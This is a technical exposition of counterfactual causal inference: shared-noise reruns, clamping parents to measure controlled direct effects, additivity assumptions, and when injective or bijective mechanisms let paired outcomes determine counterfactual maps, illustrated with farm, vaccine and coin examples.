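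For patients and plots, the objection is right about the coupling. No fertiliser trial, for example, will narrow the range for the share of weeded plots that fertiliser harms. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026), which looks for the experiments that would best narrow such ranges, classes the joint outcome under both treatments as an assumption that no trial can measure. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) accepts that the coupling is an arbitrary choice and separates it from the parts of the model that experiments can usually test, so an analyst can change the coupling without changing the rest. Many tasks don't need a coupling. Heinze-Deml and colleagues, for example, work out which variables cause which without making any assumption about noise across worlds.

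The objection fails for a program whose noise we have recorded, because we can check the claim that the edited model would have produced C by running that model with the same noise. The sampler's code and the stored noise also determine which column of the table applies. Hindsight sampling is less reliable because it infers the noise from the text and may assume the wrong sampler. If the text came from an inverse-CDF sampler, Gumbel noise inferred from it does not show what that sampler would have done.

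Reruns of a simulator, however, only test claims about the simulator. Suppose it infects a person whenever U is below their infection risk, which is 0.3 without the vaccine and 0.1 with it. Reruns show that 10% of people are infected either way, the vaccine protects 20%, and it harms nobody. If the program instead uses 1 − U in the vaccinated world, the infection rates stay the same, but the vaccine now protects 30%, and another 10% are infected only if vaccinated. We can't determine from data on real infection rates which program is right, so Dawid's objection still applies to the disease itself.

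Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, takes a position between Dawid and Pearl. He agrees with Dawid that we shouldn't invent unrealistic noise variables to make a model deterministic, but argues that counterfactuals can have meaning without them. If a probabilistic model already includes every real cause, he treats its outcomes under different settings as independent. He applies this to language models and regards the pseudorandom generator as an implementation detail to ignore, so the edited model would produce A, B or C with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, whatever the original token was. This suits questions about the model as an abstract probability distribution. But for a particular program with a stored generator state, a rerun gives a definite answer, and the generator is one of the causes of the output.

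### Counterfactuals that an experiment can sample

Experiments can address some questions about two worlds even when each mechanism can run only once per case. Raghavan and Bareinboim call a counterfactual distribution realizable if some sequence of physical actions can draw samples from it. The key action is to change the value of a cause that one mechanism receives while the other mechanisms still receive the original value.

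In one of their examples, auditors suspect that an automated speeding camera penalises certain car colours. Colour might also affect how fast people drive, for instance because other motorists react to it. The auditors take footage of a blue car and recolour it red, so the ticketing system receives a red car moving at the blue car's speed. On the farm, a similar experiment would feed the crop at its roots without feeding the weeds. That would directly sample the yield of fertilised plots with the weeds they would have had without fertiliser, so we would no longer need to assume that the two noises are independent.

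Raghavan and Bareinboim give an algorithm that determines whether a distribution is realizable with a given set of actions. If the experimenter can change every cause separately for each variable it affects, the test is to list every variable the distribution depends on, with the setting under which it is needed. If the same variable appears under two different settings, no experiment can sample the distribution. Outcomes of one case under two treatments always fail this test, so the fundamental problem of causal inference follows as a special case.

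The two outcomes in a shared-noise pair can come from different mechanisms. Raghavan and Bareinboim imagine a college that uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another for scholarships. The college wants to know whether applicants who pass the admission screen but fail the scholarship screen would still have failed the scholarship screen had they been of another race. If the models can infer race only from the name, the college can send the same application to both under different names. In simulations, nearly half of 1,000 classifiers trained with ordinary interventional fairness measures had an unfair gap of more than 5 percentage points, while almost all of those trained directly on the counterfactual measure met the requirement. Since both models are programs, the college could also run each one twice on the same application, which the one-run assumption rules out for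 patients.

Realizable data can also help answer questions about counterfactuals that no experiment can sample directly. In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) study which of these counterfactuals become identifiable or easier to bound with such data.

Quantum systems offer another way to learn about a coupling. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (Gilligan-Lee, Yīng and colleagues, 2025) considers a cause and an outcome stored in quantum systems and linked by a quantum version of the mechanism. The experimenter puts the cause into a superposition of its settings, runs the mechanism once, and measures cause and outcome together. For a yes-or-no cause and outcome, one measurement result has a probability equal to the share of cases in which the outcome follows the cause, plus a quarter of the share in which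 the outcome is the same either way. For a device with the same response shares as the rash example, this probability is 0.325 + s/2, so repeated measurements would determine s, which the trial could only place between 30% and 60%. The method requires no shared-noise pairs, because each run can have fresh noise. It identifies the joint distribution of outcomes under any two settings, but with three or more settings it may leave the joint distribution across all of them undetermined.

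## Clamping the other parents to isolate one response

If we rerun a case with the same noise but change X, everything downstream of X can change. When one of those downstream variables, Z, is also a parent of Y, the change in Y combines its response to X with its response to Z. We can separate the two responses by clamping Z, which means intervening to hold it at a chosen value while X changes. The procedure below combines standard parts and has no established name.

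1. List all the parents of Y and pick one of them, X, to vary.
2. Clamp every other parent at a chosen value.
3. Run the case with X = x and record Y.
4. Restore the same noise, keep the clamps, run the case with X = x′ and record Y again.
5. Repeat at other clamp levels, and then with other cases.

If Y has one other parent and it is clamped at z, the two outcomes are f(x, z, u) and f(x′, z, u). Only X differs between them, so any change in Y is a response to X.

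Take a model with two equations:

Z = 2X + U_Z

Y = XZ + U_Y(1 + X)

For a case with u_Z = 1 and u_Y = 0.5, three runs give these values.

| Run | X | Z | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| X changed, Z clamped at 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| X changed, Z recomputed | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Moving X from 0 to 1 changes Y by 1.5 if Z is clamped at 1, and by 3.5 if Z is recomputed from its own equation using the new value of X.

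### Controlled direct effects and total effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines the controlled direct effect as the change in the response when all other parents are clamped, and the total effect as the change when everything downstream is recomputed. Pearl's example is a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis. Pregnancy also raises the risk of thrombosis, and the pill prevents pregnancy, so the pill's total effect depends on how likely the women in a population are to become pregnant. The direct effect is a more stable biological relationship that can carry over from one population to another.

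Like other average effects, the average controlled direct effect does not require shared noise. An experimenter can randomise both X and Z, as if they were two treatments, and compare separate groups. In the example, the direct effect of moving X from 0 to 1 with Z clamped at z is

(z + 2u_Y) − u_Y = z + u_Y.

In a trial with Z clamped at 1, the two groups differ by 1 on average if U_Y averages zero. Comparing worlds that share the same noise also gives the effect for each case, which is 1.5 when u_Y is 0.5 and would be 0.5 if u_Y were −0.5.

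*Causal mediation analysis with double machine learning* (2020) warns that subtracting the direct effect from the total does not generally give the indirect effect unless the two causes do not interact. Here X and Z interact through the product XZ, so raising Z from 1 to 3 adds 2 to Y when X is 1 and nothing when X is 0. The result of the subtraction therefore depends on where we clamp Z. It is 2 if we clamp Z at 1, but if we clamp Z at 3, the direct effect is 3.5 and nothing remains.

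Pearl distinguishes the controlled direct effect, measured with the other variable clamped at a fixed level, from the natural direct effect, measured with it clamped at the level each case would have had without treatment. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only if treated, and the treatment works only with aspirin. Her natural direct effect is zero because she takes no aspirin when untreated, but her controlled direct effect is not zero if aspirin is clamped at a positive dose. Measuring the natural direct effect generally requires rerunning the same case. With a program, we can run the case at X = 0, read off Z, and clamp Z at that value in the next run. We did this in the table, so 1.5 is also the natural direct effect for that case.

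### An edge that unpaired data miss

The exclusive or of two bits, written xor, is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Let Y = X xor U, where U is a fair coin. Y copies X when U is 0 and does the opposite when U is 1, so changing X always changes Y. But X would appear to do nothing in a trial, as with the earlier patients who recover under exactly one of two settings. One shared-noise pair with different values of X is enough to reveal the edge from X to Y.

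In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) measures how much information can stay hidden in this way, even from experiments that set several variables at once. One of his constructions has m input bits and m output bits. Each output is the parity of a hidden subset of the inputs, xored with its own fair coin. There are 2^m possible subsets for each output, and every choice of subsets gives the same interventional distributions. For most choices, specifying the counterfactual answers takes about m² further bits.

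With ten inputs and ten outputs, it takes about 100 bits to specify which inputs belong to each output's subset, and no unpaired experiment can provide them. Eleven runs with the same noise are enough to find them all, with one baseline run and then one run with each input flipped in turn. An output changes exactly when the flipped input belongs to its subset.

The xor edge also bears on what counts as a direct cause. Eberhardt quotes the philosopher James Woodward's definition, under which X directly causes Y if some intervention on X changes Y, or its probability distribution, while interventions hold all the other variables fixed. With an xor edge, intervening on X changes Y but leaves its probability distribution the same.

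A nearly fair coin is almost as troublesome as an exactly fair one. If U equals 1 in 49% of cases, Y equals 1 in 49% of cases under do(X = 0) and 51% under do(X = 1). A trial would need about 5,000 cases in each arm for this difference to reach two standard errors.

A single pair in which Y doesn't change is weaker evidence. On the farm, fertiliser affects every plot type except type 3. To conclude that X has no effect on Y at a given clamp level, we need pairs that cover the noise values that matter. We should also rerun some cases with nothing changed. If Y changes anyway, the runs don't share their noise. With independent coins, Y would differ in half of all pairs whether or not the edge existed.

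Pairs at one clamp level give the joint distribution of the two outcomes and, for some mechanisms, a map from each outcome to its counterpart.

### Why clamping removes confounding

The noise terms of Z and Y may be related, for instance because the same soil affects both weeds and grain. Z then carries information about Y's noise, so comparing cases that happen to have the same Z can mislead.

Suppose that in the example U_Y is always half of U_Z, and that both average zero. An analyst randomises X, records Z without setting it, and compares the cases in which Z is 3. Those with X = 1 must have u_Z = 1 and u_Y = 0.5, which gives Y = 4. Those with X = 0 must have u_Z = 3 and u_Y = 1.5, which gives Y = 1.5. The difference is 2.5, but the average controlled direct effect at Z = 3 is 3. The two results differ because matching the cases on Z selects different values of u_Y for X = 1 and X = 0.

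If the experimenter sets Z to 3 in every case, Z no longer depends on U_Z. The noises are still related, but U_Z no longer affects Y, and Z carries no information about U_Y. The outcomes under do(X = x, Z = z) therefore follow the distribution of f(x, z, U_Y), with U_Y drawn from its usual distribution. This gives the correct difference of 3. Shared noise alone would not have fixed the analyst's selection problem. If we ran pairs only on cases whose Z happened to be 3, each pair would be correct, but their average would describe only those cases.

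Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2012) note in *Noisy-OR Models with Latent Confounding* that intervening on all variables but one reveals the direct causes of the remaining one, even if there are hidden common causes. For n variables, n such experiments determine the whole graph, provided each edge shows up in the distributions. Experiments on one variable at a time usually show whether X affects Y, but not whether the effect is direct. They can also mislead about joint interventions. In one example with two causes, passive data and single-variable experiments suggest setting both causes to 0 to make the outcome likely, but setting both to 1 works best.

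### One clamp level gives one slice

Each clamp level shows how Y responds to X at one value of Z. In the worked example, the effect of moving X from 0 to 1 is 1.5 at Z = 1 and 3.5 at Z = 3. Without an assumption about the form of f, these two effects don't determine the effect at Z = 2. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) points out that the direct effect can depend on the clamp level even when X doesn't influence Z, because X and Z can interact in their effect on Y.

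A badly chosen clamp level can hide an edge completely. Suppose Y is 1 exactly when all ten of its binary parents, including X, are 1. Changing X then affects Y only when the other nine are all 1, which is one of 512 possible clamp levels. This is why *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (2012) defines a direct cause by whether Y varies with X for *some* values of all the other variables. Experiments that change one activation of a neural network at a time can miss effects for a similar reason.

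The slices also need to come from the same cases, because using different cases at each level would again leave the coupling unknown. Running one case at all four settings of two yes-or-no parents gives its complete response function, which is one row of the farm's table. Running many cases this way gives the share of cases in each row. The number of runs per case doubles with each additional yes-or-no parent, so running every setting soon becomes impractical.

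### When single-variable experiments predict joint ones

Additivity removes much of this work. If

f(x, z, u) = g(x, u) + h(z, u),

then the h term cancels whenever we compare two values of X at the same z and u. Every clamp level gives the same response to X. The farm works this way, since weeds cost one sack whether or not the plot gets fertiliser.

Additivity can even make joint interventions unnecessary. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf, 2025) uses two models with a hidden common cause C to show that they are necessary in general. In both models, A₁ equals C, and A₂ can be 1 only if A₁ and C are both 1. In the first model, Y is 1 only if A₁, A₂, C and a noise bit U are all 1. The second model is the same except that Y does not depend on A₁.

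If we observe passively or set only A₁, A₂ can be 1 only when A₁ is 1, so the extra condition on A₁ makes no difference. If we set only A₂, A₁ equals C, and both models already require C to be 1, so the condition again makes no difference. The models differ only when we set A₁ to 0 and A₂ to 1 together. Y is then never 1 in the first model, but it is 1 in a quarter of cases in the second if C and U are independent fair coins.

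They then assume that each cause A_k contributes a separate term f_k(A_k, C_k) to the outcome, where the hidden variable C_k may influence both A_k and Y but no other cause directly. The terms can have any shape, and the remaining noise is also additive. For two causes, their decomposition gives

E[Y | do(a₁, a₂)] = E[Y | do(a₁), a₂] + E[Y | a₁, do(a₂)] − E[Y | a₁, a₂].

The first term on the right is an average over cases in which the experimenter sets A₁ to a₁ and A₂ happens to be a₂. The contribution of A₁ is therefore unconfounded, while that of A₂ is confounded. The second term reverses these roles. Adding the two terms gives both unconfounded contributions plus both confounded ones, and subtracting the passive average removes the confounded ones. For example, if the three averages on the right are 12, 9 and 14, the average under the joint intervention is 7.

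The method needs the passive, single-variable and joint settings to cover the same range of combinations of causes. In 100 simulated systems with five causes each, its error came close to that of a model trained directly on joint experiments, but it needed more than ten times as much data to reach a similar accuracy. If only some causes interact, one can put them in a block, run joint experiments within that block, and assume additivity only between blocks.

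Additivity needs support from outside the single-variable data. Russo and Somers (2026), in *Operationalising Relative Causal Knowledge*, consider adult earnings as an outcome of teacher quality T and childhood neighbourhood N, with both scaled to average zero:

earnings = αT + βN + γTN + noise.

A study that varies only T averages over N, which removes the product term and leaves α. A study that varies only N likewise gives β. Neither identifies γ, which determines whether good teachers help most in poor neighbourhoods, most in good ones, or equally everywhere. Russo and Somers prove more generally that, under mild conditions, infinitely many joint responses fit the same pair of single-cause reports.

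If γ is zero, we can use the two studies to calculate how much better teaching would have to be to offset a disadvantaged neighbourhood. Each year of childhood in a county one standard deviation worse lowers adult earnings by about 0.5%, or about 9% over 18 years. A year with a teacher one standard deviation better raises them by about 1.3%. Offsetting the loss therefore takes about seven such years, or teachers about 0.54 standard deviations better throughout 13 years of school. If γ is not zero, this answer is wrong, and we could not tell from either study.

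Other restrictions on the mechanism can serve a similar purpose. In the noisy-OR model that Hyttinen and colleagues use, each cause that is present has an independent chance of producing the outcome, which occurs if at least one succeeds. Suppose the outcome occurs in 20% of cases without X and 60% with it, and that X has no indirect effects. X can change the outcome only in the 80% of cases where nothing else produces it, so its chance of success is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5. If X also acts through intermediate variables, Hyttinen and colleagues compare only cases in which those variables are 0. They prove that passive data and suitable single-variable experiments identify the whole model, even when hidden common causes link the background disturbances.

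### Clamping when part of the model is hidden

So far the experimenter has known which variables are the parents of Y. In many systems the connections vary and have to be discovered. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (Orujlu, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which a context, such as a nerve cell's type, influences both which connections form and how each cell responds to its inputs.

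For a given context and set of parents, repeated joint clamping can provably identify each variable's response distribution, meaning its distribution at each joint setting of those parents. The experimenter must be able to set and measure both contexts and values, and to work out the connections by repeatedly probing the same system. The result covers only settings that the interventions can reach.

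To test for a connection from X to Y, the experimenter clamps all the other possible parents of Y and checks whether changing X changes the distribution of Y. The connections stay the same between probes, but the noise is redrawn each time. The test works if every connection changes the distribution of Y for at least one setting of the clamped parents. If Y is the xor of X and a fair coin flip, changing X never changes the distribution of Y, so the test misses the connection.

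Hidden connections also limit what ordinary clamps can show. Orujlu and colleagues give an example in which X connects to Y in only some cases. Without the connection, Y equals 1 with probability 1/2.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with the connection | 50% | 80% |
| Y = 1 if connected and X = 0 | 20% | 31.25% |
| Y = 1 if connected and X = 1 | 80% | 68.75% |
| Y = 1 overall under do(X = 0) | 35% | 35% |
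| Y = 1 overall under do(X = 1) | 65% | 65% |

Setting X gives the same results in both models, but intervening on the connection itself distinguishes them. If we make Y copy X wherever the connection exists and set X to 1, Y is 1 in 75% of cases in the first model and 90% in the second.

The same pattern appeared in a detailed computer simulation of the human retina. In an altered version of the simulation, 40% of the synapses from light-sensitive cells to the next layer, the bipolar cells, were blocked, and the rest were strengthened to compensate. Clamping the voltage of one light-sensitive cell affected the bipolar cells in much the same way in the original and altered versions. Setting all the working synapses to a common test strength produced a difference between the versions about three times as large.

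In another experiment, they clamped all the bipolar cells of one type at voltages from −70 to −20 millivolts and recorded the retina's output cells. The responses followed an S-shaped curve with its midpoint near −37 millivolts. The curve describes the whole pathway between the two kinds of cell, and they don't treat it as a measurement of a single synapse.

Shared noise can make some of the clamps unnecessary. To find what signal a connection carries from X to Y, we can replace the signal with a series of constants and look for the one that reproduces the original outcome. If each run has new noise, we must clamp Y's other parents and compare distributions of outcomes. When the runs share the same noise, the other parents take the same values each time without being clamped, so we can compare the outcomes of a single case. This works only if different signals always produce different outcomes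 for that case. Orujlu and colleagues treat replays with the same noise as an idealised option, and their main result does not rely on them.

Even complete response distributions don't determine f, as the xor edge shows. Orujlu and colleagues say that recovering f from them requires further assumptions about the noise, for example that it is additive and has a known distribution.

### Missing parents, leaky clamps and unreachable values

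Overlooking a parent is a more serious problem when X influences it. If we had overlooked Z in the worked example, we would have recorded a change of 3.5 and wrongly called it the direct effect at Z = 1. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* notes that a controlled effect can still be meaningful when we clamp only some of the intermediate variables, but the effect then includes any influence that passes through the others. If X does not influence the missing parent, that parent becomes part of the noise, and a shared-noise pair holds it at the same value in both runs, although we can't choose the value.

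An imperfect clamp on Z lets some of X's influence reach Y through Z. Suppose the clamp blocks only 90% of the change in Z. When X moves from 0 to 1, Z then moves from 1 to 1.2 instead of staying at 1, and Y changes by 1.7 instead of 1.5. Recording Z in both runs would show that it moved, but not whether the clamp affects Y by some other route, as the heavy spreader does by packing down the soil.

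Sometimes it isn't clear what a perfect clamp would be. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) stresses that a controlled direct effect has meaning only if the analyst can describe a well-defined intervention on the intermediate variable. For example, one could hold a patient's weight constant through diet, exercise or surgery, and each might affect her health differently.

A perfect clamp can create a combination that never occurs naturally. In the worked example, let X be 0 or 1 and let U_Z lie between 0 and 1. Then Z is at most 1 when X is 0 and at least 2 when X is 1, so X = 1 and Z = 1 never occur together unless someone intervenes on Z. Suppose the equation for Y also includes the term 10X · max(0, 2 − Z). This term is zero whenever Z follows its own equation, so neither passive data nor experiments on X alone can detect it. But with Z clamped at 1, moving X from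 0 to 1 changes Y by 11.5.

That number correctly describes f at the clamped setting, but most of it comes from a part of the mechanism that normally does nothing. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such parts hidden pathways, which are inactive for the internal states a network naturally reaches but can influence its behaviour under an intervention. The paper notes that they can be harmless but can also undermine claims about how the network normally works. In this example, no clamp level avoids unnatural combinations of X and Z, because Z never naturally takes the same value under both settings of X.

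## Injective mechanisms: when one outcome reveals the noise

For some mechanisms, two runs per case can replace a run at every parent setting. The outcome of the first run identifies the noise, so all cases with the same outcome at that setting respond in the same way to every other setting.

In the mechanism Y = f(p, U), p is a complete parent setting, such as X = 1 and Z = 0. The mechanism is injective in the noise at p if different noise values always give different outcomes there. Anyone who knows f can then recover u from the outcome. For example, if Y = X² + U and we see Y = 11 at X = 3, then u must be 2. But if Y = X + U² and we see Y = 7 at X = 3, u could be 2 or −2.

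Injectivity in a parent, a separate property from injectivity in the noise, means that for any one case, different values of the parent give different outcomes. Y = X + U² has this property, but Y = X² + U does not, because X = 3 and X = −3 give the same outcome. If we know the case, injectivity in a parent lets us infer the parent's value from the outcome, whereas injectivity in the noise lets us identify the case from the outcome and the parents.

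A mechanism is bijective in the noise if it is injective and can also produce every value in the outcome's stated range. Suppose Y = X + U and the stated range is all real numbers. If U can be any real number, the mechanism is bijective at every X. If U lies between 0 and 1, the mechanism is only injective. At X = 0, for instance, no value of U gives Y = 5.5. Injectivity is enough to recover the noise from outcomes that actually occurred.

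### Bijective generation mechanisms

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues call f a bijective generation mechanism if it is bijective in the noise at every parent setting. The class includes three families of models that were already widely used. In the table, y is a case's outcome at the setting p₀, and the last column gives the same case's outcome at another setting p.

| Family | Mechanism | Noise behind y | Outcome at p |
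|---|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | g(p) + U | y − g(p₀) | y + g(p) − g(p₀) |
| Location-scale | l(p) + s(p)U, with s(p) > 0 | (y − l(p₀))/s(p₀) | l(p) + s(p)(y − l(p₀))/s(p₀) |
| Post-nonlinear | h(g(p) + U), with h invertible | h⁻¹(y) − g(p₀) | h(h⁻¹(y) + g(p) − g(p₀)) |

With additive noise, changing the setting adds the same amount to every case's outcome. This is a strong assumption, and the effect of fertiliser on the farm violates it. In a location-scale model, the effect can vary with the noise. The earlier example Y = XZ + U_Y(1 + X) is a location-scale model when X is above −1. With Z clamped at 1, moving X from 0 to 1 turns an outcome y into 1 + 2y, which is why 0.5 became 2. In a post-nonlinear model where h is the exponential function, changing the setting multiplies every outcome by the same factor.

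In all three families, increasing the noise moves the outcome in the same direction at every setting. Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity*, study mechanisms for which this does not hold. Their motivating application is robotics, where the same small disturbance can push an object in opposite directions depending on how the robot touches it. Their simplest example is Y = sgn(X)·U, where sgn(X) is 1 for positive X and −1 for negative X. This mechanism is bijective in the noise at every nonzero X, but increasing the noise raises the outcome at X = 1 and lowers it at X = −1.

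They use the same example to show that bijectivity alone does not determine counterfactuals when the data are unpaired. If U is standard normal, the mechanisms Y = sgn(X)·U and Y = U give the same trial results, as the earlier pair U and 1 − U did. A further assumption can distinguish them, such as the strict monotonicity in the noise that *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) requires for one-dimensional outcomes. When the noise is shared, a single pair of outcomes, 0.7 under X = 1 and −0.7 under X = −1, rules out Y = U.

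### One reference setting is enough

Let p₀ be a reference setting at which f(p₀, ·), the mechanism as a function of the noise alone, is injective. The rest takes three steps.

1. A case yields y₀ = f(p₀, u). Only one noise value can produce this outcome, so u = f(p₀, ·)⁻¹(y₀).
2. At another setting p, the same case yields y = f(p, u).
3. Substituting the first equation into the second gives y = T(y₀), where T = f(p, ·) ∘ f(p₀, ·)⁻¹.

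The map T inverts the mechanism at p₀ to recover the noise, then applies the mechanism at p to that noise. Chen and Du define this map for bijective models and call it the counterfactual transport. Each pair (y₀, y) with shared noise is one point on the graph of T, so with enough pairs we can trace the whole graph without observing the noise or knowing f.

Each setting p has one such map. If Y₀ is the random outcome at the reference setting, the outcomes at settings p₁, p₂, … are T₁(Y₀), T₂(Y₀), … The pairs also give the distribution of Y₀, so we can draw a value of Y₀, apply all the maps to it, and get one draw from the joint distribution over all the settings, even though we never ran a case at more than two of them. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) describes this kind of calculation as a push-forward, which means applying a map to every draw from a distribution. *What is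 a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) notes that finding a case's counterpart does not involve the distribution of the noise.

For example, let U be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the reference outcome be U itself. At p₁, the mechanism adds 0.5 to U and subtracts 1 if the result reaches 1. At p₂, it squares U. Pairs for p₁ include (0.2, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.3), and pairs for p₂ include (0.2, 0.04) and (0.8, 0.64). A case that yields 0.3 at p₁ must have a reference outcome of 0.8, so it would yield 0.64 at p₂. We can infer this even though no pair compares p₁ with p₂. With 100 settings, the 99 kinds of pairs that include the reference setting are enough, out of 4,950 possible.

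The map for p₁ jumps from almost 1 down to 0 at a reference outcome of 0.5, so it is not monotone. The derivation still holds, because it only uses the inverse at p₀. For the same reason, the mechanism doesn't have to be injective at the other settings. For example, if every case yields 0 at some p₃, the map to p₃ is constant.

Coverage matters because pairs trace a map only over the reference outcomes that occur in the data, and only for the settings we tried. If all the reference outcomes lie below 0.5, we can't tell from the pairs where the map sends an outcome of 0.8. A finite number of pairs also leaves gaps between neighbouring points. We can fill them by assuming that the map is smooth, but we could then miss a jump.

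Chen and Du prove a related result for entire models. If two bijective models have the same causal order, the same observational distribution with density positive everywhere, and the same transports, then every counterfactual question has the same answer in both. They consider the theorem difficult to apply because the transports are hard to verify in practice. But in a program that we can rerun, we can measure the transports one variable at a time by setting that variable's parents in both runs.

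The pairs also test the injectivity assumption. If two cases have the same reference outcome but different outcomes at p, then f is not injective at p₀, provided that the runs share their noise and the measurements are exact. Injectivity fails in the farm example because, among weeded plots that yield 4 sacks without fertiliser, some yield 8 with it and others still yield 4.

A function f that passes the test may still not be injective, because it may give the same outcome for noise values whose differences never matter, like the clay and sandy plots with identical yields. The derivation still works in that case, because it only requires that cases with the same reference outcome also have the same outcome as each other at the settings we ask about.

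### Three coins

Without injectivity, a question can remain unanswered even with unlimited shared-noise pairs. Suppose Y is a yes-or-no variable whose parent has three settings, and let Y₀, Y₁ and Y₂ be the outcomes of one case at these settings. In model A, all three are independent fair coin flips. In model B, Y₀ and Y₁ are independent fair coin flips, and Y₂ = Y₀ xor Y₁.

| Y₀, Y₁, Y₂ | Model A | Model B |
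|---|---|---|
| 000, 011, 101, 110 | 12.5% each | 25% each |
| 001, 010, 100, 111 | 12.5% each | 0% |

For any two of the settings, both models give each of the four combinations of outcomes in 25% of cases. In model B, for instance, Y₂ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever Y₀ is, because Y₁ is an independent coin. So data on pairs of outcomes can't distinguish the models, even if it covers all three pairs of settings. But among cases with Y₀ = 1 and Y₁ = 1, Y₂ is 1 with probability 1/2 in model A and probability 0 in model B.

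The difference can matter in practice. If Y = 1 means recovery and the settings are three treatments, at least one treatment works for 87.5% of patients in model A but only 75% in model B.

Running the same case at all three settings distinguishes the models, because model B never produces an odd number of 1s, while model A does so half the time. If model A is true, the chance that ten such triples all fit model B is 1 in 1,024. The example extends to k settings if the outcomes at the first k − 1 settings are independent fair coin flips and the last outcome is 1 exactly when an odd number of the others are 1. Any k − 1 of these outcomes are independent fair coin flips, so only running the same case at all k settings reveals the pattern.

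The reference argument fails here because a yes-or-no outcome can distinguish at most two noise values, while model A has eight and model B has four. In model B, however, Y₀ and Y₁ together identify the noise. These two outcomes can therefore replace the single reference outcome, and runs at three settings show how a third outcome depends on them. The same is true of the farm, where a weeded plot's yields with and without fertiliser together identify its type.

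The example also shows that whether two models are equivalent can depend on the definition of equivalence. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) counts two models as counterfactually equivalent if their twin models agree. Twin models contain only two worlds, so models A and B are equivalent by this definition. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* requires agreement across any number of worlds, so by its definition they are not equivalent. It represents each mechanism by the joint distribution of its outcomes over all parent settings, which the pairwise distributions do not determine in this example.

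### What many-to-one mechanisms still reveal

A mechanism is many-to-one at a setting if several noise values give the same outcome there. Abduction then gives a probability distribution over those noise values. If Y = U² at the reference setting and Y = U at another, a reference outcome of 4 means the other outcome is 2 or −2. From pairs of outcomes with the same noise, we can learn how often each occurs, but not which will occur in a new case.

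A better algorithm for recovering the noise does not restore the missing sign. In *The Causal Round Trip*, Wu, Wang and Li (2025) tested diffusion models, which generate data from noise in many small steps, on an outcome proportional to U². Reversing the steps exactly gave an error of 0.77 in the estimates of individual effects, compared with 1.38 for approximate reversal. They divide the total error into algorithmic, modelling and representational parts. Exact reversal removes only the algorithmic part, and the error from the lost sign is representational.

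**Thresholds.** In the earlier simulator, an infection without the vaccine shows only that U is below 0.3. The vaccine lowers the threshold to 0.1, so the chance that this person would have been infected if vaccinated is one in three. Runs at other risk levels narrow the range. If a person is infected at a risk of 0.3 but not at 0.2, U lies between 0.2 and 0.3.

With a threshold mechanism, we can find the joint distribution by running only two worlds at a time. These paired runs show that anyone infected at a lower risk is also infected at a higher one. Once we know this for every pair of settings, the infection rates determine the share of people with each pattern of outcomes across all the settings.

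**ReLUs.** A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Let Y = max(0, g(p) + U), where g is 0 at p₀ and 2 at p₁, and U is uniform between −3 and 3. A positive outcome at p₀ determines u exactly, and the outcome at p₁ is then 2 higher. But in half of all cases the outcome at p₀ is 0, so u could be anything from −3 to 0, and the outcome at p₁ could be anything from 0 to 2.

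Taking p₁ as the reference setting removes this gap. An outcome y at p₁ always becomes max(0, y − 2) at p₀. One sixth of cases still give 0 at p₁, so the mechanism is not injective there either, but all of those cases also give 0 at p₀.

A mechanism with discrete outputs can be injective, as in Y = X xor U, where U is a coin flip. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) places this mechanism in a family like the earlier one in which half of all patients recover in either arm of a trial. A share λ of cases always yield 0, another share λ always yield 1, and the rest respond to X, half of them in each direction. The outcome stays the same in a share 2λ of pairs, so a large collection of pairs identifies λ. But unless λ is 0 or ½, a single outcome does not reveal whether that case responds to X.

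Sometimes the separate distributions are enough to rule out a map. *Canonical Representations* gives an example in which the outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability at one setting, and 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability at the other. A map from two values can't produce all three, and a map in the other direction can't combine probabilities of 1/3 to make 1/2. In the rash trial, any map from the outcome without the drug to the outcome with it would make the probability of a rash with the drug 0, 0.4, 0.6 or 1, but the trial found 0.7.

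**Noise with more dimensions than the outcome.** Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification of Continuous Outcomes with a Curvature Sensitivity Model*, object that bijective mechanisms are unrealistic in medicine because a disease such as cancer has many hidden causes, including genes, nutrition and lifestyle. Many causes pose no problem if they always act through the same total, which can then serve as the noise. The difficulty arises when they combine differently at different settings.

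In their example, U₁ and U₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The outcome is U₁ + U₂ − 1 without treatment and U₁ − U₂ + 1 with it. If a patient's untreated outcome is 0, we know only that U₁ + U₂ = 1. Her treated outcome would be 2U₁, which could be anything from 0 to 2 and averages 1. A second model gives the same distributions in a trial, but under it the treated outcome for such a patient averages about 1.114.

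Melnychuk and colleagues prove that, for smooth mechanisms in general, passive and trial data place no useful bounds on this average. They obtain useful bounds by limiting how sharply each set of noise values that produces the same outcome can curve. Shared-noise pairs would not require this limit, because the pairs whose untreated outcome is close to 0 would directly show the distribution of the treated outcomes.

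An outcome can also reveal only some components of the noise. In another example from Tan and colleagues, a contact either sticks or slips, and this determines the sign of the outcome. The outcome is U_Y if U_S ≤ σ(x) and −U_Y otherwise, where U_Y is positive, U_S is uniform between 0 and 1, and x is the setting. Suppose σ is 0.8 at the actual setting and 0.5 at another, and the outcome was 3. Then U_Y is exactly 3, but we know only that U_S is at most 0.8. If the two noises are independent, the outcome at the other setting would be 3 with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and −3 otherwise.

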